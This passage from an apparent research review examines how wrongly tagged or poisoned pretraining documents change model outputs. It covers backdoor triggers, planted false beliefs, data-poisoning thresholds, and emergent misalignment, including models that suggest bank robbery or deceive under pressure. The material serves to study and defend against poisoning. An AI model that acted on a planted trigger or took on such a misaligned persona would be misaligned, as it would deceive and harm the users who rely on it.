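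The next experiments made the tags less reliable. The parameter α is the share of definitions under the reliable tag that agree with the answers, and also the share under the unreliable tag that disagree. At α = 0.5, the tags carried no information and the model did not distinguish between them, though it still absorbed definitions that agreed with the answers better than those that did not. As α rose, the model distinguished more between the tags. At α = 0.95, the tag mattered more than whether the definition agreed with the answers. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model was more likely to give the name from a false definition with the reliable tag than the name from a true definition with the unreliable one.

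A source that is wrong one time in twenty can thus still make a model more likely to learn its errors. In this experiment, those errors contradicted several answers in the training data, yet the model learned them better than true statements from a source it had learned to discount. If pretraining works the same way, people who forge a trusted tag will influence text written under that tag and also make the model learn their claims more thoroughly.

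The effect appeared in answers to questions that had no tag. The mixture formula describes only what a model writes when given a tag, so it does not cover this harm. A cooldown might not remove it either, since what the model has absorbed may remain available without the tags. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, could not recover which tag an alias's definition had carried. The model therefore seems not to look up the tag when it answers. More likely, the tag affected how training changed the parameters.

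Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the first stage aligns the parameter changes from reliable definitions with those that improve the answers. In their measurements, the two kinds of change pointed in more similar directions for the reliable tag. However, after training on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen before, the model named the people behind those aliases better than the people behind aliases with the reliable tag. This result does not fit a simple account of learned trust. The first stage may partly have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag.

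It is uncertain how strongly this effect occurs in pretraining. It became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, so it could be larger in current models. But it weakened with larger batches (the groups of examples a model processes before each update), and developers use large batches in pretraining. A small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed only a weak effect. The experiment also depends on other examples that show which source is right. A corpus contains many independent statements that a model could use to check an encyclopedia, but far fewer that would show whether a "human" tag is correct.

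### Recognising a document's type from a short text

For a model to resist a wrong tag, it has to recognise from the text that the tag is wrong. Higuchi and colleagues, whose models trained with tags on artificial grammars did badly on short prompts, looked for this ability by training linear probes to identify a document's grammar from a model's activations. After five tokens, the probes did clearly better than chance on the model trained without tags, but only about as well as chance on models trained with detailed tags. After 50 to 100 tokens, most of the gap had disappeared.

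The amount of information in the tag made a large difference. Five binary choices determined each grammar, and the tags specified one, three or all five of them.

| Choices revealed by the tag | Correct completions after 5 tokens | After 10 tokens | After 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

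Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two steps. To continue a text x without a tag, a model has to infer which tag j the text would have had, and then write what usually follows under that tag:

p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j) · p(j | x)

Training with tags makes the first factor easier to learn because the tag gives the model j. It also gives the model less practice with the second factor, which matters only when the tag is missing. The tagged model can do better than the untagged one when the prompt is long, because j is then easy to infer, but it does worse when the prompt is short.

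The second factor also provides evidence against a wrong tag, so weakening it should make the model rely more on the tag at the start of a document. A very detailed tag, such as a full web address, should then outweigh a short prompt more strongly than a coarse tag such as "human" would.

A few wrong tags in training seem unlikely to restore the missing ability, although nobody has tested this. They might help, because they would reward a model for checking the text against the tag. But half of the training documents in these experiments had no tag, which already strongly rewarded the models for inferring the grammar, and they still failed after five tokens. A flip rate of 1% would affect far fewer documents.

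The ability also may not have been entirely missing. At the fifth token, all the models predicted the next token almost equally well, with losses of 0.8866 to 0.8867. A model that had learned nothing of the grammar should have done worse. The completion test is stricter because one mistake anywhere makes the whole sequence count as wrong, and after a one-token prompt even the model trained without tags scored zero. Tags may have made errors more likely in long completions while barely affecting single predictions. If so, the effect on reliance would be smaller than the probes suggest.

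### Missed labels when removing a capability

Shilov and colleagues varied label errors in pretraining, but the model never read the labels, which determined what parts of the network an example could change. They tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Filtering, which drops every story labelled Spanish, quickly lost its effect as label errors increased. The model learned a good deal of Spanish even when the labels missed only a small share of the Spanish stories.

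Shilov and colleagues' alternative is selective gradient masking. In each layer of a 64-million-parameter model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units for Spanish. Stories labelled Spanish could change only the reserved part. For a quarter of the English stories, they switched the reserved part off so that the model learned to work without it. All other stories, including Spanish ones not labelled as such, trained the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

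Gradient masking lost its effect much more slowly. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the model learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. That is a leakage of 0.7%, whereas filtering leaks 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every story the filter misses. A filter that missed 1% of the Spanish would let through about 7 million tokens, so it would leak more than gradient masking does when the labels miss 20%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% for miss rates up to 40% and was lower in larger models, though even the largest was tiny by current standards.

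The missed Spanish stories do little harm because the correctly labelled ones have already taught the network to store Spanish in the reserved parameters. When Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly unlabelled stories would change each part of the network, the Spanish ones mainly affected those parameters. The method also worked when a real classifier supplied the labels and made errors. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, it removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did at the same loss on general topics, but it slowed general learning by about 5–6%.

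The steep curve for filtering measures how well the model learns Spanish, which tags don't control. A model learns the most from its first examples of a language, so the first few million tokens that the filter misses cause much of the damage. Conditional training keeps the Spanish stories in the corpus under their own tag, so the model learns fluent Spanish even if every tag is right. Wrong tags affect when it writes Spanish. A developer who needs a model that can't write Spanish therefore can't get one through tags, however reliable they are. If Spanish only needs to be rare under the English tag, a few wrong tags don't cause the same sudden loss.

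Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and likewise found filtering very sensitive to label errors. But filtering with a poor classifier became highly effective again, given enough pretraining, when they lowered the threshold so that it missed less medical text and removed more harmless text. A developer can similarly withhold the trusted tag from doubtful documents. Unlike filtering, this still lets the model learn from those documents.

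### Pretraining with flags and with noise

The closest pretraining experiment in which a model receives a mark of reliability is in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, by Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026). They replaced about 10% of the tokens in the training text with wrong ones that were plausible according to a small language model, and measured the damage as the increase in loss on clean text. In some runs, they added a flag to the internal representation of every token, marking it as genuine or corrupted. During testing, they flagged every token as genuine, much as a user supplies a trusted tag.

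The flags removed 39% of the damage in a GPT-2 model and 41% in a SmolLM2 model. Yuan and colleagues also used the same information to exclude the corrupted tokens from the loss, so the model never learned to predict them. This removed none of the damage and made the GPT-2 model slightly worse. The corrupted tokens still served as context for later tokens, and without the flags the model had no indication that this context was unreliable.

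This supports marking bad text over only excluding it from the loss, but the flags were always right. An unflagged corrupted token would look genuine to the model, so errors in the flags should reduce the benefit, though the experiment doesn't show by how much. Each flag also marks a single token after the model has predicted it, whereas a document tag comes before the text and affects every prediction.

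In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied the share of bad documents in pretraining but did not use tags. They trained models with 160 million parameters on web text in which random tokens replaced up to half of the sequences, then measured the loss on clean text. Training briefly on artificial sequences beforehand reduced the harm from noise. After 65 million tokens of this training, a model with 1 billion parameters needed up to 49% less ordinary text to reach the same loss.

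Guo and colleagues' design would suit a study of wrong tags. They kept the model and training settings fixed, changed only the noise, and repeated each small run three times. In the runs without noise, the final loss varied by 0.001 to 0.002 between repetitions, so the design could detect even slight changes in average loss. But average loss on clean text doesn't measure steering. Random tokens are also easy to recognise as noise, while an AI-written article tagged "human" may be fluent, accurate and hard to distinguish from the documents around it.

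Gao and colleagues did not vary the share of wrong tags in pretraining, and neither did Fan and colleagues in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. Gao and colleagues also did not study how tagging interacts with later training, such as the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. That training could weaken the model's reliance on a tag, or it could make the model rely on another cue, as happened in Jia and Wu's experiments.

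The error rates in the available results are also much higher than those that matter most for safety. The highest reliability below 1 that Jia and Wu tested with repeated runs was 0.98, so one cue in 50 was wrong, and they placed the wrong cues at random. Extending their curves to one wrong tag in 10,000 would mean extrapolating to an error rate 200 times lower, from choices between a few options to free writing, and from random errors to errors that someone may have chosen.

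## Average drift: how far a few wrong tags change ordinary outputs

Suppose that 0.1% of the documents under a trusted tag are wrongly tagged, and that nobody picked them to suit particular prompts. A developer could argue that this hardly matters because the other 99.9% dilute them. This argument from dilution assumes that the model reproduces the wrong documents in proportion to their share, so about one output in 1,000 resembles them. It also assumes that people use each output once, so a bad output does only a small amount of harm, and that learning from the wrong documents doesn't change the other 999 outputs. If all three assumptions hold, the mixture bound limits the average drift to 0.1 percentage points for any kind of output.

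The evidence on these assumptions comes from experiments that added false or harmful text to training data. None of them used document tags.

### Do outputs copy the share?

On average, models roughly reproduce the share of false statements in their training data. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on statements about well-known facts. Some statements gave a plausible false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. The rate was 27–33% when half were false, and above 55% when 90% or more were. Typically, 25–35% of responses gave neither answer. Excluding those, the models trained on 10% false statements gave the false answer roughly 7–14% of the time, which is close to the share in training.

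The average hides differences between facts. A model's preference on each fact tended to stay the same for much of training and then switch abruptly. At a 10% share, the models still favoured the truth on average, but on some questions they had already moved towards the falsehood. A 7% average can therefore mean that a model gets a few facts wrong nearly every time.

Models can also learn disproportionately little from a small share of the training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from the biographies until they made up about 30% of the mixture. At 20%, it still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, because a small model lowers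 its loss more by learning general patterns of web text than by storing facts that rarely appear.

This is weak protection against wrong tags. The critical share falls as models grow, so a share of wrong tags that seems safe in a test on a small model could still affect a large one. The critical share also depends on how much there is to learn. The 70-million-parameter model was trained on 320,000 biographies with five facts each. When Gu and colleagues kept only a random subset, so that each remaining biography appeared more often, models memorised more biographies. A single false claim or a habitual tone takes far less capacity than thousands of biographies, so a model could probably learn it at a much lower share.

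### Many samples, and a choice among them

Even if the model copies the share exactly, the risk grows with the number of outputs. When a share η of outputs comes from the wrong component, meaning the part of the learned distribution that reflects the wrongly tagged documents, the chance that n independent samples include at least one of these is

1 − (1 − η)ⁿ

| Samples | Chance of at least one from the wrong component, at η = 0.1% |
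|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Whether this matters depends on how much harm a single bad output can do. One bland AI-written paragraph among 1,000 human-like ones does a user very little harm, but one line of code that opens a security hole can do as much damage as a hundred such lines, and an attacker may be able to keep asking until it appears. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) allow for repeated attempts when they measure an attack that makes a model reveal its confidential prompt. They draw ten samples and report the largest leak.

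Many systems raise the risk further by drawing several answers and keeping the one that a scoring program or a person rates highest. The table also gives the share of final outputs that would come from the wrong component if the selector always chose its text when available. Choosing the best of 100 samples would then raise a contamination share of 0.1% to 9.5%.

A milder preference has a smaller but still noticeable effect. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and outputs from the wrong component score one standard deviation higher on average. If the system keeps only outputs at least three standard deviations above the ordinary average, 0.13% of ordinary outputs pass, compared with 2.3% of outputs from the wrong component. This filtering raises the wrong component's share of outputs from 0.1% to 1.7%. With an advantage of two standard deviations, its share rises to 10.5%.

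This problem can affect an authorship tag. A user who asks for a human-written research paper and keeps the best of 1,000 drafts is selecting for quality. If the AI-written papers in the corpus are better than the human ones, the user is also selecting for drafts that resemble the AI-written papers, which defeats the purpose of the tag. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model will infer an AI author from exceptional quality. Here, choosing the best draft produces the same result even if the model makes no such inference.

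Selecting by agreement has the opposite effect. If a program draws three independent answers and keeps the one that at least two of them share, the wrong component supplies two of the three only about three times in a million at η = 0.1%. The method works for questions with short answers that a program can compare, but not for essays or research proposals, where no two good outputs agree.

### Narrow bad data and broad changes

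Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, most directly challenges the assumption that learning stays local. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced Betley and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They found the same effect with bad advice. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

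To find out how much bad data this takes, Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Broad misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and only at 75% for insecure code. At just 5%, the behavioural tests still showed no misalignment, but a pattern of activity inside the model that they call the "toxic persona" had already strengthened. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens one who would give such answers and who also has opinions on other subjects.

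Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, found that GPT-4o tolerated even more wrong data. In their results, moral alignment changed noticeably only when more than 75% of the financial, health or legal data was wrong, and wrong code had no effect at any share tested. But the paper's discussion contradicts these results by reporting a tenfold rise in dangerous outputs at 10–25% wrong data, so the 75% threshold deserves little weight.

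Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a much lower threshold in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary instruction data and tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. With 1% bad data, the honesty score fell by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the models before fine-tuning. On a separate test of deception, Qwen's rate was 22.8% with 2% bad data and 18.9% after training on clean data alone. Most of that gap arose because clean training lowered the rate from the original model's 21.7%. Llama's deception rate was 30.6% with 30% bad data but only 26.7% with 50%. The 1% figure is a warning worth following up, but the results are too erratic to use it as an estimate of the threshold.

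### Why dilution can hide the effect

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give one reason ordinary tests may find so little. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked the usual questions. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, models trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained under this prompt even with only 5% insecure code.

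The same pattern appeared with recipes. In one dataset, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. GPT-4o trained with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time. The model had generalised beyond bad recipes, but it gave misaligned answers only in settings that resembled the bad examples.

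This is consistent with the model attributing documents to different authors. If all the training data is bad, the model can explain it with a single bad author. If only a recognisable part is bad, the model fits the data better by assuming a good author for most contexts and a bad one for the rest. Diluting the bad data with good data then protects ordinary prompts well but does little for prompts that resemble the bad data.

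### Null results and doubtful baselines

Other experiments found little or no broad change even without dilution. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models entirely on insecure code and compared them with the same models trained on secure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned in both runs. The change appeared late in training, and stopping just before it preserved an average of 93% of the coding skill. Because the largest models were the most susceptible, a null result in a small model is weak evidence about current large ones.

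Part of the reported effect may come from fine-tuning itself. *Position* (2026) trained models on harmless sets of preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological, and a standard grader classed 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers as misaligned. An earlier study had reported 4.0% for models trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the behaviour was sensitive to minor properties of the data. Differences in response length accounted for much of the apparent, almost immediate improvement in misaligned models after training on a few good examples. For such reasons, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts only the increase in misalignment over a model trained on matched harmless data.

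These objections weaken the case for a low threshold more than the case that the effect exists. Schreiber and Goldstein used secure code as the harmless control, and the two largest susceptible models still changed. But none of the fine-tuning studies establishes a broad change when only 0.1% of the training examples are bad.

Pretraining may work differently, since the model has no settled behaviour yet. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using invented documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. When about 1% of the training text showed AIs choosing badly, the model picked the misaligned option in 51% of related questions, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary data. On topics the documents did not cover, both models picked it 40% of the time. After further training as an assistant, the model trained on the bad examples behaved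 slightly better than the ordinary one.

Good examples had a much larger effect. The same 1% share of documents about AIs choosing well cut the rate from 45% to 9% on related questions and from 40% to 6% on the other topics, so the change can spread to new topics. The bad documents may have had a small effect because the model had already learned from the many stories of misbehaving AIs in ordinary web text. Consistent with this, removing AI-related text lowered the rate to 31%.

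### False claims planted without a trigger

Someone who wants a model to repeat a false claim to every user doesn't need a trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pretraining models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They replaced 0.1% of the data with conversations that always favoured one side of a comparison. Half of the 100 comparisons were between products, such as two brands of printer. The rest were about facts, and the conversations always favoured the wrong answer, such as that California is larger than Texas.

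Zhang and colleagues then trained the models as helpful and harmless assistants and asked them questions with new wording. The attack counted as a success when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. Models trained on the planted data favoured these answers in more comparisons than clean models did, for both products and facts, so the assistant training had not removed the bias. They tested shares below 0.1% only for an attack that used a trigger, so the result doesn't show that 0.1% is the smallest share that works for planted beliefs.

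The planted text's share of the whole corpus is a poor measure of this kind of contamination. If the 100 million planted tokens were divided evenly, each comparison had about a million tokens, all favouring the same answer. Ordinary web text seldom compares two printer brands for high-volume printing, so the planted text could outnumber all other text on that question despite being a tiny part of the corpus.

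Medical claims can apparently spread even when they make up a smaller share of the training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which 0.001% of the data was medical misinformation. Harmful completions of adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change. Those tests mostly cover other topics, so they are a poor way to detect a change in a few medical answers.

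Later work has repeated the basic effect in continued training and examined how far it spreads. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. Matched models were trained on true statements in the same positions. After 1,000 statements per country, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital on 96–100% of direct questions.

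In a game that followed, a fixed program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the matched models, partly because its rule could correct one wrong answer. But with Gemma-2-9B, the program's accuracy fell 26.4 points, from 88.1% to 61.7%, and the false capital accounted for only 10.3 of those points. Mixed answers also led it to pick cities that appeared in none of the false statements about that country.

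The falsehoods themselves had little effect on general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, Qwen3.5-9B lost 4.4 points after training on the false capitals, but the matched model lost nearly as much. The 0.3-point difference between them is within the range of chance. Studies that measure the harm of false data against the original model may therefore overstate it, because most of this loss would have occurred with true data too.

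During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said 24 people faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on data in which these posts made up under 2% of the tokens, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Fifteen of its 36 answers included a claim of arson arrests, compared with one of 36 after neutral training. Thirteen of the 15 came from prompts that didn't mention arson. Only seven repeated the figure of 183, so an audit that searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

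### What a trusted tag might change

A tag could make such contamination worse by concentrating it. Suppose false documents make up 0.001% of a corpus, and all of them carry a trusted tag that covers 1% of the corpus. They then make up 0.1% of the tagged portion, a hundred times their share of the whole corpus. If models absorb more from sources that have proved reliable, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues found, the false claims might also have more influence on answers given without the tag.

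A tag could also confine the effect. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, which adds a fixed instruction to every bad training example so that the model connects the behaviour with the instruction. In one experiment, the bad examples gave answers that fitted Hitler's biography, and the instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Models trained with the instruction said they were Hitler nearly every time it was present and almost never when it was absent. Models trained without it said so 31% of the time. The confinement was incomplete, because even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character brought the behaviour back in some models.

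An accurate "untrusted" tag on bad documents might similarly restrict most of the bad behaviour to that tag. A wrong tag instead puts bad documents under the trusted tag, where the user least wants them. The comparison exaggerates the danger, though, because the instruction in these experiments accompanied only bad examples, whereas a trusted tag with 0.1% contamination accompanies 999 good documents for every bad one. Training should therefore lead the model to associate the tag with good behaviour, and to imitate the exceptions only when the text contains further evidence for doing so.

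A cooldown may help more with untagged prompts than with tagged ones. When Dubiński and colleagues followed training on insecure code with 10,000 examples of harmless chat, GPT-4o's misaligned answers almost disappeared under ordinary prompts. With the coding prompt, the rate was still 0.41%, about ten times the rate under ordinary prompts. If tags act like that prompt, a model that passes its tests without a tag could still have some of the problem when a tag is present.

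### When the drift is negligible

The dilution argument mostly holds for scattered errors and ordinary prompts. In the earlier example of insults, a contamination share of 0.1% raises the rate under the tag from 2% to 2.05%. A developer would need more than a million samples from each of two models to detect that difference reliably. The broad changes in the fine-tuning studies mostly appeared when the share of bad data was hundreds of times higher, and even in the disputed 1% result it was ten times higher.

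The same 0.1% is no longer negligible when a system draws thousands of outputs and one failure does serious damage, or when a selector favours the style of the wrong documents. It also matters when the wrong documents agree on a subject that the rest of the tagged text barely covers, because they then make up much more than 0.1% of the tagged text on that subject. If a tag covers a million documents, 1,000 wrong ones spread over every subject would be hard to notice, but 1,000 that all recommend the same little-known medicine could determine what the model writes about it.

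## Triggers and rare prompts: when a few wrong tags matter most

The bound on average drift applies to documents sampled by giving the model only the tag. Most users also add a prompt, and the drift then depends on the share of wrong tags among the tagged documents that resemble the prompt.

### Contamination given a prompt

Let z be any feature that a model can recognise in a prompt, such as a phrase, a language, a subject or a standard of work. Let f₁ be its frequency among the wrongly tagged documents and f₀ its frequency among the rightly tagged ones. Of N documents that carry the tag, ηN carry it wrongly, and ηf₁N of those have the feature. Another (1 − η)f₀N documents have the feature and deserve the tag. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives

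contamination given z = ηf₁ / [ηf₁ + (1 − η)f₀]

The odds show more clearly what the prompt does:

odds of a wrong tag given z = η/(1 − η) × f₁/f₀

The feature multiplies the odds of a wrong tag by f₁/f₀, so rarity alone does no harm. If one document in a million concerns medieval bell-founding in both groups, contamination is the same for a prompt about bell-founding as for any other. Wrong documents become the majority of those with the feature once f₁/f₀ exceeds roughly 1/η, which is 1,000 for a contamination share of 0.1%. The logarithm of f₁/f₀ is the weight of the text in the earlier account of the ideal learner.

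| Prompt | η | f₁ | f₀ | Contamination given the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature equally common in both groups | 0.1% | any | same as f₁ | 0.1% |
| Danish, where a detector misses only Danish AI pages | 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 50 | 4.8% |
| A forger's trigger | 0.01% | 1 | 1 in a million | 99% |
| Work of exceptional quality | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 91% |
| Work beyond any human's ability | above 0 | above 0 | 0 | 100% |

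Suppose a trusted tag covers ten million documents, and a forger added 1,000 of them, all containing the same odd trigger phrase. The phrase also appears by chance in one genuine document in a million, or about ten. A prompt with the phrase therefore matches about 1,010 documents, 99% of them forged. Across ordinary outputs under the tag, the forged documents change the frequency of any kind of text by at most 0.01 percentage points.

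The same thing can happen without an attacker. Suppose a million documents are tagged "human-written", but an AI wrote 1,000 of them. A user asks for a level of quality that one in 100 of the AI documents reaches, but only one in a million of the human ones. About ten AI documents and one human document then match the request, so 91% of the matches are AI-written. A detector that let through a tenth as many AI documents would lower this to 50%. To lower it to 1%, only about one in a million of the tagged documents could be AI-written.

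### Why requests for superhuman work are rare prompts

If a user asks for work beyond any human's ability, no correctly tagged document meets that standard, so f₀ is zero by definition. The contamination given the prompt is then 100%, however small η is, as long as at least one wrongly tagged document meets the standard. If none does, the formula divides zero by zero and the model has to extrapolate. When AI documents are better on average, the share of wrong tags rises with quality, and a model that has learned this trend would predict that the share is highest for superhuman work. A nearly accurate authorship tag could therefore fail at the task Hubinger and colleagues most need it for.

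The 91% depends heavily on the assumed frequencies. If quality follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, those frequencies imply that the AI documents are better by about 2.4 standard deviations on average. If they were better by only one standard deviation, they would make up about 8% of the documents that fit the same request. They would then exceed half only at a standard that one human document in several trillion meets, and no corpus is that large. Much AI text on the web comes from content farms and may be worse than human writing on average. If so, asking for quality would favour the human documents. The problem grows as AI systems improve and more of their best work gets the wrong tag.

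The prompt also has to contain good evidence that the text is high quality. A title and a request for excellence are weak evidence, because mediocre papers have ambitious titles too. An ideal learner given only those would mostly write ordinary human work, which is safe but not what the user wanted. The first half of a brilliant proof is much stronger evidence. Even after a weak prompt, the odds can shift toward an excellent author during generation, because each excellent paragraph the model writes is further evidence of one.

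AI-written text is not necessarily harmful. The 91% measures how often the model imitates an AI despite the human-author tag, and the danger depends on what kind of AI it imitates.

### How many documents a trigger takes

A real network needs repeated examples to learn a pattern that an ideal learner would notice as soon as it appeared in the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient ratio for a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that many tokens, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase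 to gibberish. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

A model had learned the behaviour if it wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about equally strong and appeared at similar points in training.

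Two other behaviours showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included examples in which the text switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of these examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success tracked the number of them the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In a poisoned Pythia model, scores on standard tests changed by at most one percentage point, so such tests would not have revealed the problem.

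These results have several limits. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and a model may need more examples to learn a more complicated one. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and none of the models were trained with document tags.

The word "constant" also needs qualifying, because model size and dataset size grew together in the main experiment. Larger models learn more from each example, so their greater sensitivity may have offset the greater dilution in larger datasets. Only the two smallest model sizes show the effect of more data at a fixed model size, and there the amount of data varied by a factor of four.

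### Why a count can matter more than a percentage

The formula helps explain the near-constant number. Write n₁ for the number of wrongly tagged documents with the feature and n₀ for the number of rightly tagged ones with it:

contamination given z = n₁ / (n₁ + n₀)

If the trigger occurs in no genuine document, n₀ is zero, and an ideal learner that sees the trigger expects the forger's text whether the corpus has a million documents or a trillion. Adding clean documents does not weaken the association, because none of them contains the trigger. On this account, 100 documents failed because the network had not learned enough from them. Souly and colleagues report a result consistent with this: the number of examples needed to plant the language switch in GPT-3.5 rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each update.

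Rare prompts differ from triggers because a larger corpus usually contains more genuine documents that match them. If a forger adds a fixed number of documents, their influence shrinks as n₀ grows. If the wrong tags come from a detector, n₁ grows at the same rate as n₀, so contamination stays the same, but the network has more examples from which to learn the pattern. A low percentage of wrong tags is also less reassuring when the tag is common. If a tag covers a billion documents and is wrong for one in a million, 1,000 documents are wrongly tagged, four times as many as were enough to produce gibberish.

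Clean data can even strengthen a trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird, each from a user called Michael and answered with a name that has gone out of use since the nineteenth century. When they asked the model unrelated questions in Michael's name, 8.1% of its answers sounded like a person of that period. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised the rate to 71.9% for Michael, while it stayed low for other user names. In another experiment, they trained the model on number lists written by a copy of itself that was instructed to answer only in German. Training on 5,000 of these lists alone had no effect, but when they were mixed with 100,000 ordinary lists, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time, although no list contained a German word.

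Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, and a stripped-down version shows the idea. Let the task have a weight a and the trigger a weight b. The p poisoned examples contain both and push a + b towards 1. The k clean examples contain only the task and push a towards 0. A penalty λ(a² + b²) keeps both weights small. The best fit has

b = p / [p + λ + pλ/(k + λ)]

Without clean examples, b stays below one half, because the model links the behaviour as strongly to the task as to the trigger. With many clean examples, b approaches p/(p + λ), which depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share, if the penalty λ does not grow with the dataset. But b stays small until p is comparable to λ, so a minimum number of poisoned examples is still needed. The bird experiment showed such a minimum in a second model, Gemma-3-4b. With 100 poisoned examples instead of 600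 in a dataset of the same size, only 7.7% of the answers sounded old-fashioned.

Correctly tagged documents could serve as the clean examples. If so, an auditor who trained a test model only on suspicious documents might see no effect, because the model would lack the contrast it needs to learn the trigger. But these were fine-tuning experiments, and even in the most diluted mixtures about 3–5% of the examples were poisoned, far more than the share of wrong tags that matters for a well-kept tag.

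*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) examines how strong a trigger has to be, using an exact solution for a very small classifier. A share π of one class is poisoned with a trigger of strength α. In a linear model, success depends on πα², so if the share is 10,000 times smaller, the trigger must be 100 times stronger. In a model that can learn its own feature for the trigger, success depends on πα⁴, so the same reduction requires a trigger only ten times stronger. Accuracy on clean data changes in proportion to π², which is negligible for small shares. Seddik and Seddik call these results consistent with a near-constant count of poisoned examples. However, the required strength still rises as the share falls, so the results explain why small shares are so effective but not why the count would be constant.

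### Replications and exceptions

Later experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than they support the specific figure of 250. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found, in 161 fine-tuning runs on an agent that uses software tools, that this number determined whether the agent learned a trigger, and that fewer than 750 examples were never enough.

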